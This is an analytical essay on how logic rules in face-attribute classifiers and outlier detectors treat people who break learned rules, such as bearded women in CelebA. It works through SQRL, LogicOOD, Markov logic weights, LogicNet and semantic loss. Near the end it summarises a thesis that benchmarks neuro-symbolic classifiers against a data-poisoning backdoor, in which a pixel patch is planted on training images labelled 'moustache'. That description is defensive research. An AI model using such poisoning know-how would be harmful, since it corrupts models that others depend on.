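The most impressive result was on intensive-care data, where error fell by about a third and SQRL recovered the accepted range of the Glasgow Coma Score without a description of the scale. Elsewhere, reducing violations did not improve predictions much. On heart disease data, removing 38% of the violations improved the model by 0.02 points, and on financial news, two methods that used no rules reached the same accuracy. On street scenes from KITTI, the dataset the rules came from, the correction removed only 0.1% of the violations.

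A broken rule can still be strong evidence of a mistake. In the object-detection task, one rule related people's size to their height in the picture, and 92% of the predictions that broke it were wrong. A system that rejected every violation would also have rejected the 8% that were right.

Naik and colleagues consider the risk that the program will learn a misleading correlation. They answer that the correlation would have to hold for 98% of the data, and that many do not. For example, dogs are often outdoors in photographs, but not 98% of the time. This standard excludes correlations with many exceptions, but it doesn't protect a small group, since a rule can pass and still be wrong about everyone in the remaining 2%. SQRL has no published results on faces, but if a program applied the 98% standard to single images, "not male implies no beard" would pass even with 2,363 bearded faces not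 labelled male, seventeen times the actual number.

Because SQRL drops outliers, its rules cannot depend on whether someone chose wool or wildlife, but a 98% standard is still about as insensitive to rare people as a one-point minimum.

### Newer methods and language models

More recent systems still rely on counting to some extent. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), which includes CelebA among its four datasets, describes building rules from training samples and weighting each rule by how often it occurs. The stated aim is for the rules to reflect the distribution of the observed data. This is reasonable for prediction, and it means that a rare combination of attributes gets a small weight by design.

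Ascárate and colleagues use counting only to obtain some of their rules. Their main contribution is a way to train a network when the data contain no violations. A network that judges whether "A implies B" holds should be trained on some cases where the rule fails. They create these cases, called chimeras, by joining the internal features of an image in which A is true to those of another in which B is false. Networks trained without chimeras classified everything as normal and had an AUROC of 0.50. With chimeras, the AUROC was 0.83 on simulated collisions, 0.90 on everyday photographs and 0.72 on home videos. A method that treats the attributes as independent scored 0.75, 0.82 and 0.49, respectively.

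If someone applied this method to the beard rule, the network could learn what a violation is by combining a man's beard with a woman's face, without any photographs of bearded women. This would remove a technical obstacle, but it would also make it easier to enforce a rule whose exceptions nobody has examined.

One demonstration by Ascárate and colleagues comes close to this. They ranked photographs labelled "man" or "woman" by an anomaly score based on a contradiction ("man if and only if not man"), and described the highest-scoring images as more distorted and "less prototypical". But an unusual-looking woman is not a contradiction, and the ranking does not distinguish between a bad photograph and a person who looks different from most. They warn that mined rules can raise anomaly scores for "legitimate but underrepresented cases", particularly when the data are biased. Their detector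 reduces false alarms by giving little weight to a rule when its condition probably doesn't apply, though they say this is not a complete fix. It would not help a bearded woman, because the condition "not male" does apply to her.

Language models can also produce rules. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) combines a model that handles text and images with inductive logic programming, an older technique that searches for formal rules consistent with a set of examples. Without inductive logic programming, the models tended to patch their rules with exceptions instead of treating negative examples (pictures that the rule must exclude) as binding.

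In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a person writes a short description of normal images, and a language model lists 20 ways an image could logically violate that description, such as a missing part or a misplaced object. The model then writes instructions for editing normal images to show each fault. In *CASCADE*, Kim, Im and Cho (2026) describe related systems in which a vision-language model sees a few normal examples and then checks an image against a written list of constraints. They find that written checks alone can go wrong because the model confuses objects or misjudges sizes, and they add visual aids to the images.

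These two systems inspect objects and their parts, and a person can usually say what belongs in the picture. Anyone would call a missing screw a fault, for example. With faces, the description of "normal" would itself be the problem. A person who writes that women have smooth chins has supplied the beard rule before any program has processed the data, and without counting the exceptions. However, unlike a program that counts labels, a language model can list exceptions if asked.

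*LLM as Detector* (2026) relies more directly on the data. A language model receives a summary of normal records from a table and writes a program that scores new records from 0 to 100. The program penalises values that are far from typical, especially those outside the range seen in the normal data, and records in regions where normal data are sparse. Because a language model can process only a limited amount of data at once, the summary reduces the data to a set of representative examples. A rare but legitimate record can therefore influence the rules only if it, or something like it, is included in the summary.

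## How breaking a rule raises a person's outlier score

A hard rule flags every image that breaks it, whatever else is in the picture. A soft rule changes the image's outlier score by an amount learned from data, and the image may still pass. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's 2025 detector uses soft rules, but it was developed from an earlier detector that used hard ones.

### Hard rules

LogicOOD, the detector introduced in *Out of Distribution Detection With Logical Reasoning*, uses a separate neural network to predict each property of an image, such as the type, colour and shape of a traffic sign. A logic program then checks the predicted combination against a list of rules. If every rule holds, the outlier score is a weighted sum of the networks' uncertainty scores. If any rule fails, LogicOOD sets the score to the threshold τ. It flags every image that scores τ or higher, so an image that breaks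 a single rule is flagged.

For German traffic signs, the three properties allow 1,720 combinations, and the rules permit 43 of them, one for each type of sign. This restriction is reasonable because traffic regulations fix what the signs look like. If the networks classify an object as a stop sign, yellow and square, either it is not a stop sign or one of the networks has made a mistake.

The paper proves that adding a rule can only shrink the set of accepted combinations or leave it unchanged, because a photograph that one rule rejects stays rejected however many others it satisfies. Each added property also creates another chance of error. If six networks are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all six are right for only 74% of images. The paper concludes that a growing system becomes "increasingly unusable but not increasingly unsafe", because it rejects more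 legitimate inputs but never starts accepting outliers that it used to reject. That is a sensible way to think about a car that can hand control back to its driver, but it leaves out the harm to a person whose photograph the system wrongly rejects.

A second experiment used pictures of 16 kinds of primate and rules that are true by definition, such as "every gibbon is a lesser ape" and "no ape is a monkey". A picture of a real primate could break one of these rules only if a network had made a mistake. The main classifier misidentified the primate in 46.8% of the legitimate pictures that the system rejected, compared with 18.6% of all legitimate pictures. The rules were catching errors, even though the usual measures count each of these rejections as a false positive.

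The beard rule lacks this property. A bearded woman breaks it when the networks are wrong about her and also when they are right.

### From rules to weights

The 2024 paper concedes that strict logic may be too inflexible for some applications and suggests adding probabilities. Kirchheim and Ortmeier do this with a Markov logic network (MLN), which gives each combination of attributes z the probability

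P(z) = (1/Z) × exp(w₁φ₁(z) + w₂φ₂(z) + …)

Here φᵢ(z) is 1 if rule i holds and 0 if it fails, wᵢ is the rule's weight, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A combination that breaks a rule of weight w is eʷ times less probable than one that satisfies it and gives the same result on every other rule.

Computing Z means adding up every possible combination. It is the same for all images, so the detector leaves it out, along with the exponential, and uses the outlier score

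D(x) = −(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …)

An image's outlier score is minus the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. Breaking rule i raises the score by that rule's weight, wᵢ, so the system can report how much each rule contributed. For example, the paper gives the stop-sign rule a weight of about 4.89, so a sign labelled "stop" scores that much higher if it is not octagonal. If a rule's weight is negative, breaking it lowers the score.

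The weights are the values that make the training images most probable. This step does not use the outliers that helped to select the rules, so CelebA's label counts give a good idea of what the weights should be.

Take the beard rule alone. Two attributes, male and no beard, have four combinations, of which three satisfy the rule and one breaks it. The model gives each of the three a relative weight of eʷ and the fourth a relative weight of 1, so the probability that the rule holds is

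3eʷ / (3eʷ + 1)

The best fit makes this equal to p, the share of training images that satisfy the rule. Solving for w gives

w = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln 3

The ln 3 is there because the rule would hold in three out of four cases if both attributes were coin flips. A weight above zero therefore means violations are rarer in the data than they would be by chance.

Wu and colleagues found 139 violations among CelebA's 202,599 images, so p / (1 − p) is 202,460 / 139, or about 1,457, and the weight is about 6.2. With other numbers of violations, it would be:

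| Images that break the rule | Share of CelebA | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Infinite |
| 139 (the actual number) | 0.07% | 6.2 |
| 1,390 | 0.7% | 3.9 |
| 13,900 | 6.9% | 1.5 |
| 50,650 | 25% | 0 |

This is an illustration, since the paper does not give the weights of its five face rules. The real detector fits all the weights together, using attributes predicted by its classifiers rather than the labels. It starts each weight at −1 and makes only ten passes through the data, so the weights may not reach the best fit and cannot become infinite.

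### The reply that soft weights adapt

In their impact statement, Kirchheim and Ortmeier respond to the worry about bias partly by saying that flexible weights allow "the algorithm to account for violations of constraints given adequate representation" in the training data. Readers can use the formula to check how much representation would be adequate.

A soft rule penalizes large groups only mildly. "Everyone is young" is false for 45,865 CelebA images, and as a hard rule it would reject all of them. As a soft rule fitted to the labels, it has a weight of only 1.2, which is ln(156,734 / 45,865). (A rule with a single attribute would hold half the time by chance, so the ln 3 term drops out.) Looking older then makes a face about 3.4 times less probable, which is the ratio of young to older faces in the collection.

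The weight falls too slowly to help small groups much, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of exceptions. Ten times as many bearded women would reduce it by ln 10, or 2.3. To reduce it to zero, CelebA would need about 50,650 images that break the rule, which is 43% of all faces not labelled male. A dataset can have a smaller share of bearded women than that and still be adequate.

Making CelebA match the population would not be enough either. Suppose 1% of women have a visible beard, which is a generous estimate, and CelebA included them in that proportion. The rule would then have 1,182 exceptions and a weight of about 4.0, still more than three times the weight for looking older. The MLN would correctly learn that these exceptions are rare, as it is designed to. The detector would still give bearded women high scores, because it is built to score rare combinations highly.

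The problem is worse when nobody in the training data breaks a rule. The best-fitting weight then has no upper limit, so a soft rule behaves like a hard one for the first person who breaks it.

### The five weights together

Fitting all five rules to CelebA's labels at once requires solving only four equations. "Young" appears in only one rule, so its weight stays the same. The other four rules form a chain that links heavy make-up to grey hair, grey hair to lipstick, lipstick to beards, and beards to gender. The table uses the counts already given for CelebA and *SwordBench*'s figure that 99.91% of the faces with lipstick have no beard.

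| Rule | Images that break it | Weight fitted alone | Weight fitted with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is young | 45,865 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Heavy make-up implies grey hair | About 77,000 to 78,000 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Lipstick implies grey hair | About 94,000 to 96,000 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Lipstick implies no beard | About 90 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Not male implies no beard | 139 | 6.2 | 5.3 |

The two rules about grey hair get negative weights, whether alone or together. Everyone without make-up automatically satisfies the first rule, yet about 38% of all CelebA images break it, and about 47% break the second. Both figures are well above the 25% that coin flips would produce. The weights would become positive only if the classifiers' predictions differed enormously from the labels.

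The two rules also overlap heavily. Park and He report a correlation of 0.802 between heavy make-up and lipstick, the strongest positive one they found between any two attributes. Given CelebA's totals for the two attributes, this implies that about 98% of the faces with heavy make-up also have lipstick.

The weight of the beard rule falls from 6.2 to 5.3 because the lipstick rule already makes beards improbable for nearly half the faces. But a bearded woman in lipstick breaks both rules, so both weights raise her outlier score.

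With these weights, a young person with heavy make-up and lipstick, no grey hair and no beard gets the lowest possible outlier score. The gender label doesn't affect this score, because a face without a beard satisfies the gender rule either way. But in practice the person is almost always a woman, as a table of label shares in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) shows.

### Scores for four people

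Someone who satisfies all five rules, such as a young man without make-up, scores −11.7, the negative of the sum of the weights. The people in the table below are invented. They have no make-up, grey hair or beard unless the table lists them, and the classifiers label their attributes correctly.

| Person | Rules broken | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman with heavy make-up and lipstick | Both rules about grey hair | −13.1 |
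| Young man wearing lipstick | Lipstick implies grey hair | −12.9 |
| Older man | Everyone is young | −10.5 |
| Young woman with a beard | Not male implies no beard | −6.4 |

A man wearing lipstick gets a lower outlier score than the same man without it. None of the five rules connects lipstick with gender, so the only rule he breaks has a negative weight. If he has a beard, he also breaks "lipstick implies no beard" and scores −6.3. If the lipstick then leads a classifier to label him not male, he breaks the gender rule as well, and his score rises to −1.0.

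The older man would get the same score with a beard or grey hair. He loses 1.2 points for his apparent age and nothing else, but many more people are in his position.

The order of the scores matters more than their size, because the threshold depends on how the detector ranks outliers and faces. Among CelebA's labelled faces, those that break one of the two beard rules rank highest, and only they score above −10.5. They number at most about 230, or 0.11% of the dataset, so any threshold that flags more than 0.11% of the faces will flag all of them.

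When the paper's rules are used on their own and set to catch 95% of outliers, they flag 41.6% of legitimate faces. At a setting that strict, a soft beard rule would flag a bearded woman, just as a hard rule does. With the illustrative weights, the detector would also flag every older person without make-up.

The beard weight would have to fall below 1.2 for her to stop ranking above the older man. With the rest of the data unchanged, that would take about 7,400 images that break the rule, more than fifty times the actual number.

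### Adding a second detector

Kirchheim and Ortmeier get their best results by combining the rules with an ordinary outlier detector, and the combination gives a smaller penalty to people who break one rule than the rules alone do. The ordinary detector uses a network's internal signals. In the Mahalanobis method, for example, the score is the distance between an image's signals and those typical of the training data, adjusted for how much the signals normally vary.

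The two kinds of score have different scales, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier first convert the second one into a number s between 0 and 1. This is the share of legitimate images that score at least as high as the image in question. An ordinary photograph might have s = 0.5, and a very unusual one s = 0.01. They estimate s from a smooth curve fitted to the scores of legitimate images, then multiply it by the rule score:

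combined score = D(x) × s

Since D(x) is nearly always negative, a small s brings the product closer to zero, which raises the outlier score. The young man who breaks no rules would score −11.7 × 0.5 = −5.9 with an ordinary photograph and −0.1 with a very unusual one. A broken rule also brings the product closer to zero, so offsetting it takes a larger s, which the second detector gives to more ordinary images.

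Suppose the threshold is −1.7. The system then flags the young man if 11.7 × s is at most 1.7, which means s is at most 0.145. By construction, s is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for legitimate images, so this happens for about 15% of photographs like his. The same calculation gives 13% for the woman with make-up and the man wearing lipstick, 16% for the older man, and 27% for the bearded woman. Across CelebA, this threshold would flag about 14% of faces, close to the rate published for the best combination without example outliers.

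The bearded woman's false flag rate is therefore nearly twice the average, but far below the 100% she would face under a hard rule. That reduction is a better argument for soft rules than the one about representation. But a soft rule doesn't help the bearded man in lipstick whom a classifier labels not male. His rule score is −1.0, so the system flags him however ordinary his photograph is, even when s is 1. The 27% rate is also correct only if the second detector rates bearded women as no more unusual than other people. It learned what is usual from the same CelebA images, so it may well rate them as more unusual, which would make the real rate higher.

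The penalty for breaking a rule is mild partly because the detector leaves out the exponential, in what looks like a computational shortcut. This does not change how the detector ranks images when it uses the rules alone, but it does when the rule score is multiplied by s. Breaking the beard rule changes the bearded woman's rule score from −11.7 to −6.4, a little over half its original size. If the detector multiplied s by the probability instead, breaking the rule would shrink the product by a factor of about 200, and almost no value of s could make up for it.

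The product also gives odd results when the satisfied weights add up to less than zero. An older, grey-haired, bearded person in lipstick whom the classifiers label not male would have a rule score of +1.4. Multiplying this by the small s of an unusual photograph would lower it, making the person look less like an outlier. Few people will have this combination, and the system would flag them either way at the threshold above.

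### Results on CelebA

Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested the detectors on CelebA with ten different random seeds. The averages, in percent, include:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | 51.1 | 91.6 |
| Soft rules (MLN) | 84.1 | 41.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 95.1 | 17.8 |
| Soft rules and Mahalanobis | 96.0 | 14.2 |
| The same, trained with example outliers | 97.9 | 7.8 |

When the rules come from a search through face labels, hard rules do barely better than guessing, and soft rules do much better. On traffic signs, where the rules come from regulations, hard and soft rules both have an AUROC of 86.2.

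The comparison is somewhat unfair to hard rules, though. The hard version probably used the same five rules. If so, it rejected everyone who wore lipstick without grey hair and everyone who looked older, which is more than 60% of the dataset by CelebA's labels. The search kept the two grey-hair rules for use with weights that can be negative, and a hard rule has no equivalent of a negative weight. A person choosing hard rules for faces would not have picked those two.

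Adding the soft rules to Mahalanobis raises the AUROC by 0.9 points. The standard errors of the two averages are 1.18 and 0.94, so the gain could be partly due to chance, although comparing the detectors seed by seed might show the gain more clearly. The paper reports a significance test for a combined detector on traffic signs but not for this one. The rules help weaker detectors more. They raise the AUROC of an ensemble, which averages the uncertainty of the attribute networks, from 83.4 to 90.4 and lower its FPR95 from 43.1% to 24.8%.

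Training with example outliers adds another 1.9 points. For this version, Kirchheim and Ortmeier train one more network to distinguish CelebA images from other pictures, and add a rule that every input should be a CelebA-like image. It's unsurprising that this works well with outliers such as landscapes and random noise, because checking whether a picture contains a face is a more direct way to reject them than checking for attributes such as a beard.

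The FPR95 figures need checking because some researchers define the term differently. If legitimate images, rather than outliers, count as positives, an FPR95 of 14.2% means that the detector misses 14.2% of outliers when it accepts 95% of legitimate faces. It then wrongly flags 5% of legitimate faces, not 14.2%.

The pytorch-ood code counts outliers as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The published numbers fit this reading. In the 2024 paper, hard rules alone have an AUROC of 86.1 and an FPR95 of 100% on traffic signs. A detector with only yes-or-no outputs that misses more than 5% of outliers can catch 95% of them only by flagging every input, which makes its false flag rate 100%. If FPR95 were instead the share of outliers missed, a value of 100% would mean the detector missed them all, and such a detector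 could not have an AUROC of 86.1.

None of these results is broken down by gender, age or any other attribute. If faces broke the beard rule at the same rate in the test set as in the full dataset, about 34 of the 50,000 test faces would break it. A false flag rate based on 34 images would be imprecise, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points if the true rate were 27%, but it would still show whether the detector flags these faces at the average rate or nearly always.

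### When the classifier hides the violation

The false flag rate would not measure the other main way the system can fail a bearded woman. If the gender classifier labels her male, the condition "not male" no longer applies, so the beard rule holds automatically. Her rule score is −11.7, the same as a bearded young man's, and the system passes on the wrong gender label without flagging her.

Training barely penalizes a classifier for assuming that every bearded face is male. In CelebA, 99.6% of bearded faces are labelled male, so a classifier that made this assumption would be wrong about only 139 images, and its accuracy would fall by less than 0.07 percentage points. Nobody has published how often the classifiers in the 2025 detector make this mistake.

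An audit based on false flags could make a bad classifier look good. Suppose the classifier labels 80 of 100 bearded women as male. At the earlier threshold, the system would flag about 12 of those 80, the same share as for young men, and about 5 of the other 20. The group's false flag rate would be 17%, close to the average of 14%, even though 80 of its 100 members had the wrong label. Anyone comparing groups would need to count wrong labels as well as false flags.

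Rules can expose a classifier's mistake only if the other classifiers do not make a matching one. Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested a version of this problem on traffic signs by making all the classifiers share one network, so that their errors would tend to coincide. The AUROC of the soft rules fell from 86.2 to 53.6. The face detector uses separate networks for its attributes, but these can still rely on the same cue. A beard, for example, is evidence for both "has a beard" and "male".

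The classifiers' mistakes also affect the weights, because the system fits the weights to predicted attributes. If the gender classifier mislabelled half of the 139 faces as male, the apparent number of exceptions would halve and the weight of the beard rule would rise by ln 2, or about 0.7. The women it labelled correctly would then get higher outlier scores. Mistakes in the opposite direction, such as labelling shadows as beards, would add exceptions and lower the weight. It is unknown which effect is larger.

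### What better violation detectors would change

Some of these failures occur because the system turns every attribute into a yes or a no before it checks the rules. A gender classification made with 51% confidence therefore has the same effect as one made with 99% confidence. Ascárate and colleagues avoid this in their chimera-trained detector, which uses an image's internal features to estimate the probability that a rule is broken. For an implication, the detector multiplies this estimate by the probability that the condition applies.

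They have not tested it on face attributes, but the formula shows what could happen. Suppose a gender classifier gives a bearded woman a 30% probability of being not male. The 2025 detector would round this down and find no violation. If the chimera-trained network put the probability of a violation at 0.9, her violation score would be 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. This is low, but it might be enough to send the photograph to a person for checking. A woman with a shadow on her jaw could also benefit, if a network that uses richer features is less likely to mistake the shadow for a beard.

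The gain in accuracy appears to come mainly from the chimeras, the training examples that combine features from different images. A simpler network trained on them, without a separate part for each step of a rule, did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.893 on everyday photographs compared with 0.899 for the full system. Developers could therefore probably improve the face detector by adding chimeras, without rebuilding the rest of it. Accuracy may not improve for every rule. For "vehicle implies land vehicle", the AUROC was 0.798, compared with 0.837 for the method that treats attributes as independent.

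Detecting rule violations more accurately would not make them a better reason to flag someone. Ascárate and colleagues define an anomaly only in relation to a given rule, and some of the rules they test are false for most of the images they apply to. For example, only 56 of the 1,884 test images labelled as showing a building are also labelled as showing a skyscraper, so about 97% break the rule "building implies skyscraper". These images show houses, towers and other ordinary buildings, and the chimera-trained network detects them as violations with an AUROC of 0.911, up from 0.869. A similar improvement on the beard rule would mean detecting bearded women more reliably.

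## Rules used to train classifiers and correct labels

Developers can also apply the beard rule earlier, when they train an attribute classifier or clean the labels it learns from. An outlier detector flags a bearded woman without changing how the classifiers describe her. If developers apply the rule earlier, no system rejects her photograph, but the classifier becomes more likely to label her as a bearded man or a beardless woman.

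The most detailed example with faces is LogicNet, a training method that Wu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025. It is meant to stop classifiers from making contradictory predictions, such as both "no beard" and "goatee" for one face.

### LogicNet's rules for CelebA

CelebA has no guide to what its attributes mean, so Wu and colleagues sorted the relationships between them by their own judgement. Only those they called strong, or "impossible in most cases", became rules. Wu and colleagues list eleven forbidden pairs:

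| Attribute | May not occur with |
|---|---|
| No beard | Five o'clock shadow, goatee, moustache |
| Not male | Five o'clock shadow, goatee, moustache, beard |
| Bangs | Receding hairline |
| Bald | Receding hairline, bangs, hat |

The first row is mostly a matter of definition, and the hat rule concerns what is visible in a photo. Only the second row is about who can have which facial features. It fits the labels closely. According to *SwordBench*, 99.96% of the CelebA training images with a moustache are labelled male, which leaves about three exceptions among 6,642. For five o'clock shadow the share is 99.91%, or about 16 exceptions among 18,177. Sideburns were classed as independent or ambiguous, so the rules allow a woman to have sideburns but not a moustache.

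Under these rules, all 139 CelebA images labeled bearded but not male count as errors before anyone looks at them. Some probably are errors, since the audit of CelebA's labels often found beards marked on beardless faces.

### Cleaning the test labels

Wu and colleagues wanted test labels without contradictions so they could test whether a classifier contradicts itself. They made CelebA-logic, a corrected version of the dataset in which every label in the validation and test sets obeys the strong rules. They took the beard and baldness labels from their own, more carefully labeled dataset. Two annotators relabeled Male, Bangs and Receding Hairline for every image in the two sets, and a third labeled 1,000 images as a check, with 93.87% agreement.

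In all, 63,557 images (31.8%) received at least one new label, and 975 images were dropped. More images changed than the validation and test sets contain, and the totals cover every kind of correction, including an earlier one to Mouth Slightly Open, so they don't show how many people got a new gender label.

The two sets hold about a fifth of CelebA, so they would contain about 27 of the 139 images if the images were spread evenly. If any of the 27 showed a bearded woman, she can no longer appear as one, because someone either marked her as male, marked her as beardless, or dropped her picture. Wu and colleagues do not discuss such a case, and all 27 may have been ordinary mistakes.

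### Training against generated violations

LogicNet trains two networks in turn, an attribute classifier and a discriminator. The discriminator receives a list of attribute values and estimates the probability that the list is consistent. The classifier is penalized for wrong attributes and for lists that the discriminator rates as inconsistent.

The discriminator needs examples of inconsistent lists, and CelebA has few. A program called Bag of Labels makes them by altering the labels of real images until they break a rule. For CelebA, it divides the images at random into four parts, one for each row of the table above. About half of the lists given to the discriminator come from this program, and half are the classifier's predictions. If the four parts are equal, roughly one list in eight describes a person who is not male and has facial hair, always as an example of a mistake. CelebA's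 original labels combine a beard with "not male" in about one of every 1,460 images.

The discriminator judges only whether the labels go together and never receives the photograph, so it could not learn that a particular bearded woman is real, however many bearded women the dataset contained. Training it on both predictions and generated labels worked better than using either alone. On CelebA-logic, LogicNet reached an accuracy of 79.08% with both, compared with 77.95% with only predictions and 78.15% with only generated labels.

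### Losing marks for a correct description

Those accuracies come from a scoring method that counts every inconsistent prediction as wrong. Judging from the published figures, one forbidden pair probably makes all of a classifier's predictions for that image count as wrong. On FH37K, another dataset in the paper, a classifier with ordinary training is right on 94.7% of the absent attributes under normal scoring and 54.6% under the strict scoring. Such a large drop is hard to explain if only the contradictory attributes are counted as wrong.

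If a classifier describes a bearded woman correctly on all forty attributes, this scoring gives it 0 out of 40, because the rules forbid the combination of a beard and a woman. A classifier that calls her a man and gets everything else right breaks no rule, so it scores 39, or 40 if the cleaned label also calls her a man.

This hardly affects the averages. The drop in the ordinary classifier's score on CelebA-logic implies that about 2.8% of its test predictions, or some 550 images, broke a rule. Only about 14 test images would have broken the beard rule under CelebA's original labels. Most violations are therefore real mistakes by the classifier, and Wu and colleagues are right that ordinary accuracy hides them. But the few correct descriptions that break a rule lower the score too.

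The main results, in percent, average the accuracy on attributes that are present with the accuracy on attributes that are absent:

| Training method | CelebA-logic, normal scoring | CelebA-logic, strict scoring | FH37K, normal scoring | FH37K, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.89 | 77.94 | 79.23 | 48.50 |
| Extra weight for rare labels (BCE-MOON) | 87.13 | 74.76 | 86.21 | 40.25 |
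| Semantic loss | 80.66 | 77.72 | 80.30 | 57.74 |
| LogicNet | 82.18 | 79.08 | 83.65 | 71.55 |

BCE-MOON has the highest normal score on both datasets but does much worse under strict scoring, because it predicts too many attributes at once. LogicNet gains about a point over its nearest rival on CelebA-logic and 13 points on FH37K. It is no better than ordinary training at recognising gender, with an accuracy for Male of 94.54% under strict scoring, against 94.78%.

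Wu and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 603,910 web photographs that have no attribute labels, and counted the predictions that broke a rule. The CelebA version of LogicNet broke a rule on 5,541 images, and the classifier trained the ordinary way broke one on 8,723. They set this test aside because the pictures had a different resolution. This kind of test counts a violation as a failure without evidence about the person in the picture.

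### The case for consistency, with and without gender

Wu and colleagues have good reasons to care about contradictory labels. Researchers studying how facial hair affects face recognition must sort photographs by facial hair, and a classifier that outputs both "clean-shaven" and "short beard" puts one photograph into two opposing groups. The same problem affects comparisons between demographic groups, which need similar hairstyles in each group to be fair. Developers of image-editing software also sort their training pictures by attribute, and contradictory labels would train the software to make the wrong change.

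None of these arguments requires a gender rule. A photograph labelled "not male" and "beard" belongs among both the women and the bearded faces, and those groups do not conflict. A study of bias would need such photographs to find out whether a system treats bearded women differently. Changing a label to satisfy the rule would move the woman into the men's group or the clean-shaven group, which is the kind of sorting error that consistency is supposed to prevent.

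FH37K shows that facial-hair labels can be kept consistent without using gender. Wu and colleagues built it from 37,565 photographs, mostly from CelebA, to describe facial hair in more detail. Its 22 attributes cover the area and length of a beard, the moustache, the sideburns and baldness, and each group includes a value for "information not visible". FH41K adds 3,712 images to fill out rare categories such as long beards. Annotators worked from written definitions, and a new annotator who relabelled 1,000 FH37K images agreed with 94.05% of the original values.

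The rules that Wu and colleagues wrote for these datasets concern only hair. A clean-shaven face cannot have a beard length, and a bearded face must have one. A moustache connected to a beard requires a beard. Every group of attributes must get an answer. A bearded woman can satisfy all of these rules as easily as a bearded man.

LogicNet's largest gains were on the two hair datasets, where no rule mentions gender. These gains are hard to compare directly with the one on CelebA-logic, because most failures on the hair datasets are missing answers, which CelebA's rules do not cover. Still, Wu and colleagues could have left out the "not male" row for CelebA and kept seven of the eleven forbidden pairs. The paper does not test how much of the one-point gain would remain without that row.

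The assumption about gender remained elsewhere in the research. When Wu and colleagues used FH37K to study how beards affect face recognition, they wrote that facial hair is generally a male characteristic and analysed only men.

### Semantic loss

A developer can also put a rule directly into the training loss, the number that a network learns to make small. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed the usual way to do it. For a rule α and predicted probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the semantic loss is proportional to

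−log Σ (over every x that satisfies α) Π (xᵢ true) pᵢ × Π (xᵢ false) (1 − pᵢ)

Each x is one complete combination of attribute values. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the individual values to get the probability of each combination, adds up the results for the combinations the rule allows, and takes the negative logarithm of the total. The loss is zero when the rule is certain to hold and grows without limit as a violation becomes certain.

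For the beard rule, let f be the probability that a face is not male and b the probability that it has a beard. Only one of the four combinations breaks the rule, and its probability is f × b, so with natural logarithms

semantic loss = −ln(1 − f × b)

A classifier that looks at a bearded woman could then receive these penalties:

| Description | f | b | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a beard, fairly sure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.66 |
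| Woman with a beard, very sure | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.92 |
| Man with a beard | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Woman without a beard | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The penalty grows as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer, and making either mistake removes nearly all of it. Xu and colleagues prove that logically equivalent rules always have the same semantic loss, so rewording "beard implies male" as "not male implies no beard" does not change the trained classifier.

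Training adds the semantic loss, multiplied by a weight w, to the ordinary loss for wrong labels. If the woman's labels are correct, the two pull in opposite directions. Counting only the two attributes in the rule, the total for her photograph is

−ln(f × b) − w × ln(1 − f × b)

which is smallest when f × b = 1 / (1 + w). With w = 0.2, the best product is 0.83, so the classifier can still describe her correctly with some confidence. With w = 1 it is 0.5. Above w = 3 it is less than 0.25, which is impossible if both probabilities are at least 0.5, so the best answer for her photograph gets her gender or her beard wrong. If the ordinary loss is an average over forty attributes and not a sum, the same thing happens at a weight of only 0.075. A real network also learns from every other face, and in CelebA almost all the other bearded faces are labelled male.

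Only her label offsets the penalty in this calculation, but developers can also use semantic loss when most of the training images have no labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% with only 100 labelled examples, using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit, which is true by definition. If developers applied the beard rule to an unlabelled photograph of a bearded woman, there would be no label to offset the penalty.

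Researchers disagree about how far the penalty distorts predictions. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) uses the example of a red and a green traffic light that must not both be on, a rule with the same form as the beard rule. The loss is lowest when the network is certain that one particular light is off, even if it has no evidence about which. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that this bias comes from a truncated version of the loss, and that the problem does not arise when semantic loss is added to the ordinary loss. Their dispute is about how the network chooses among answers the rule allows. The rule forbids the correct description of a bearded woman, so the added term penalises that description whichever paper is right.

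The benefit for face attributes looks small. In the LogicNet comparison, semantic loss scored slightly below ordinary training on CelebA-logic, and training took 8.1 hours instead of 1.8. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports that semantic loss changed average performance by at most 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the rules were correct, with larger gains on tightly constrained problems such as sudoku. The beard rule excludes only one combination in four, so it helps a classifier little with ordinary faces.

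### Fifty rules from a table of correlations

In his bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Becerra Merodio (2025) trained CelebA classifiers with semantic loss and about fifty rules to test their robustness to a backdoor attack. In this attack, someone adds a small patch of pixels to some training images and labels them "moustache", so that the finished classifier predicts a moustache wherever the patch appears. A rule that links moustaches to other attributes might make the false label harder to learn.

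The rules came from a published table of correlations between CelebA's attributes. Where two attributes tended to occur together, he wrote "X implies Y", and where they tended not to, "X implies not Y". Turning tendencies into implications, which allow no exceptions, produced rules such as these:

- a moustache, goatee, sideburns or five o'clock shadow implies male
- male implies no lipstick, heavy make-up, earrings or necklace
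- young, smiling or heavy make-up implies attractive
- chubby, a big nose or a double chin implies not attractive

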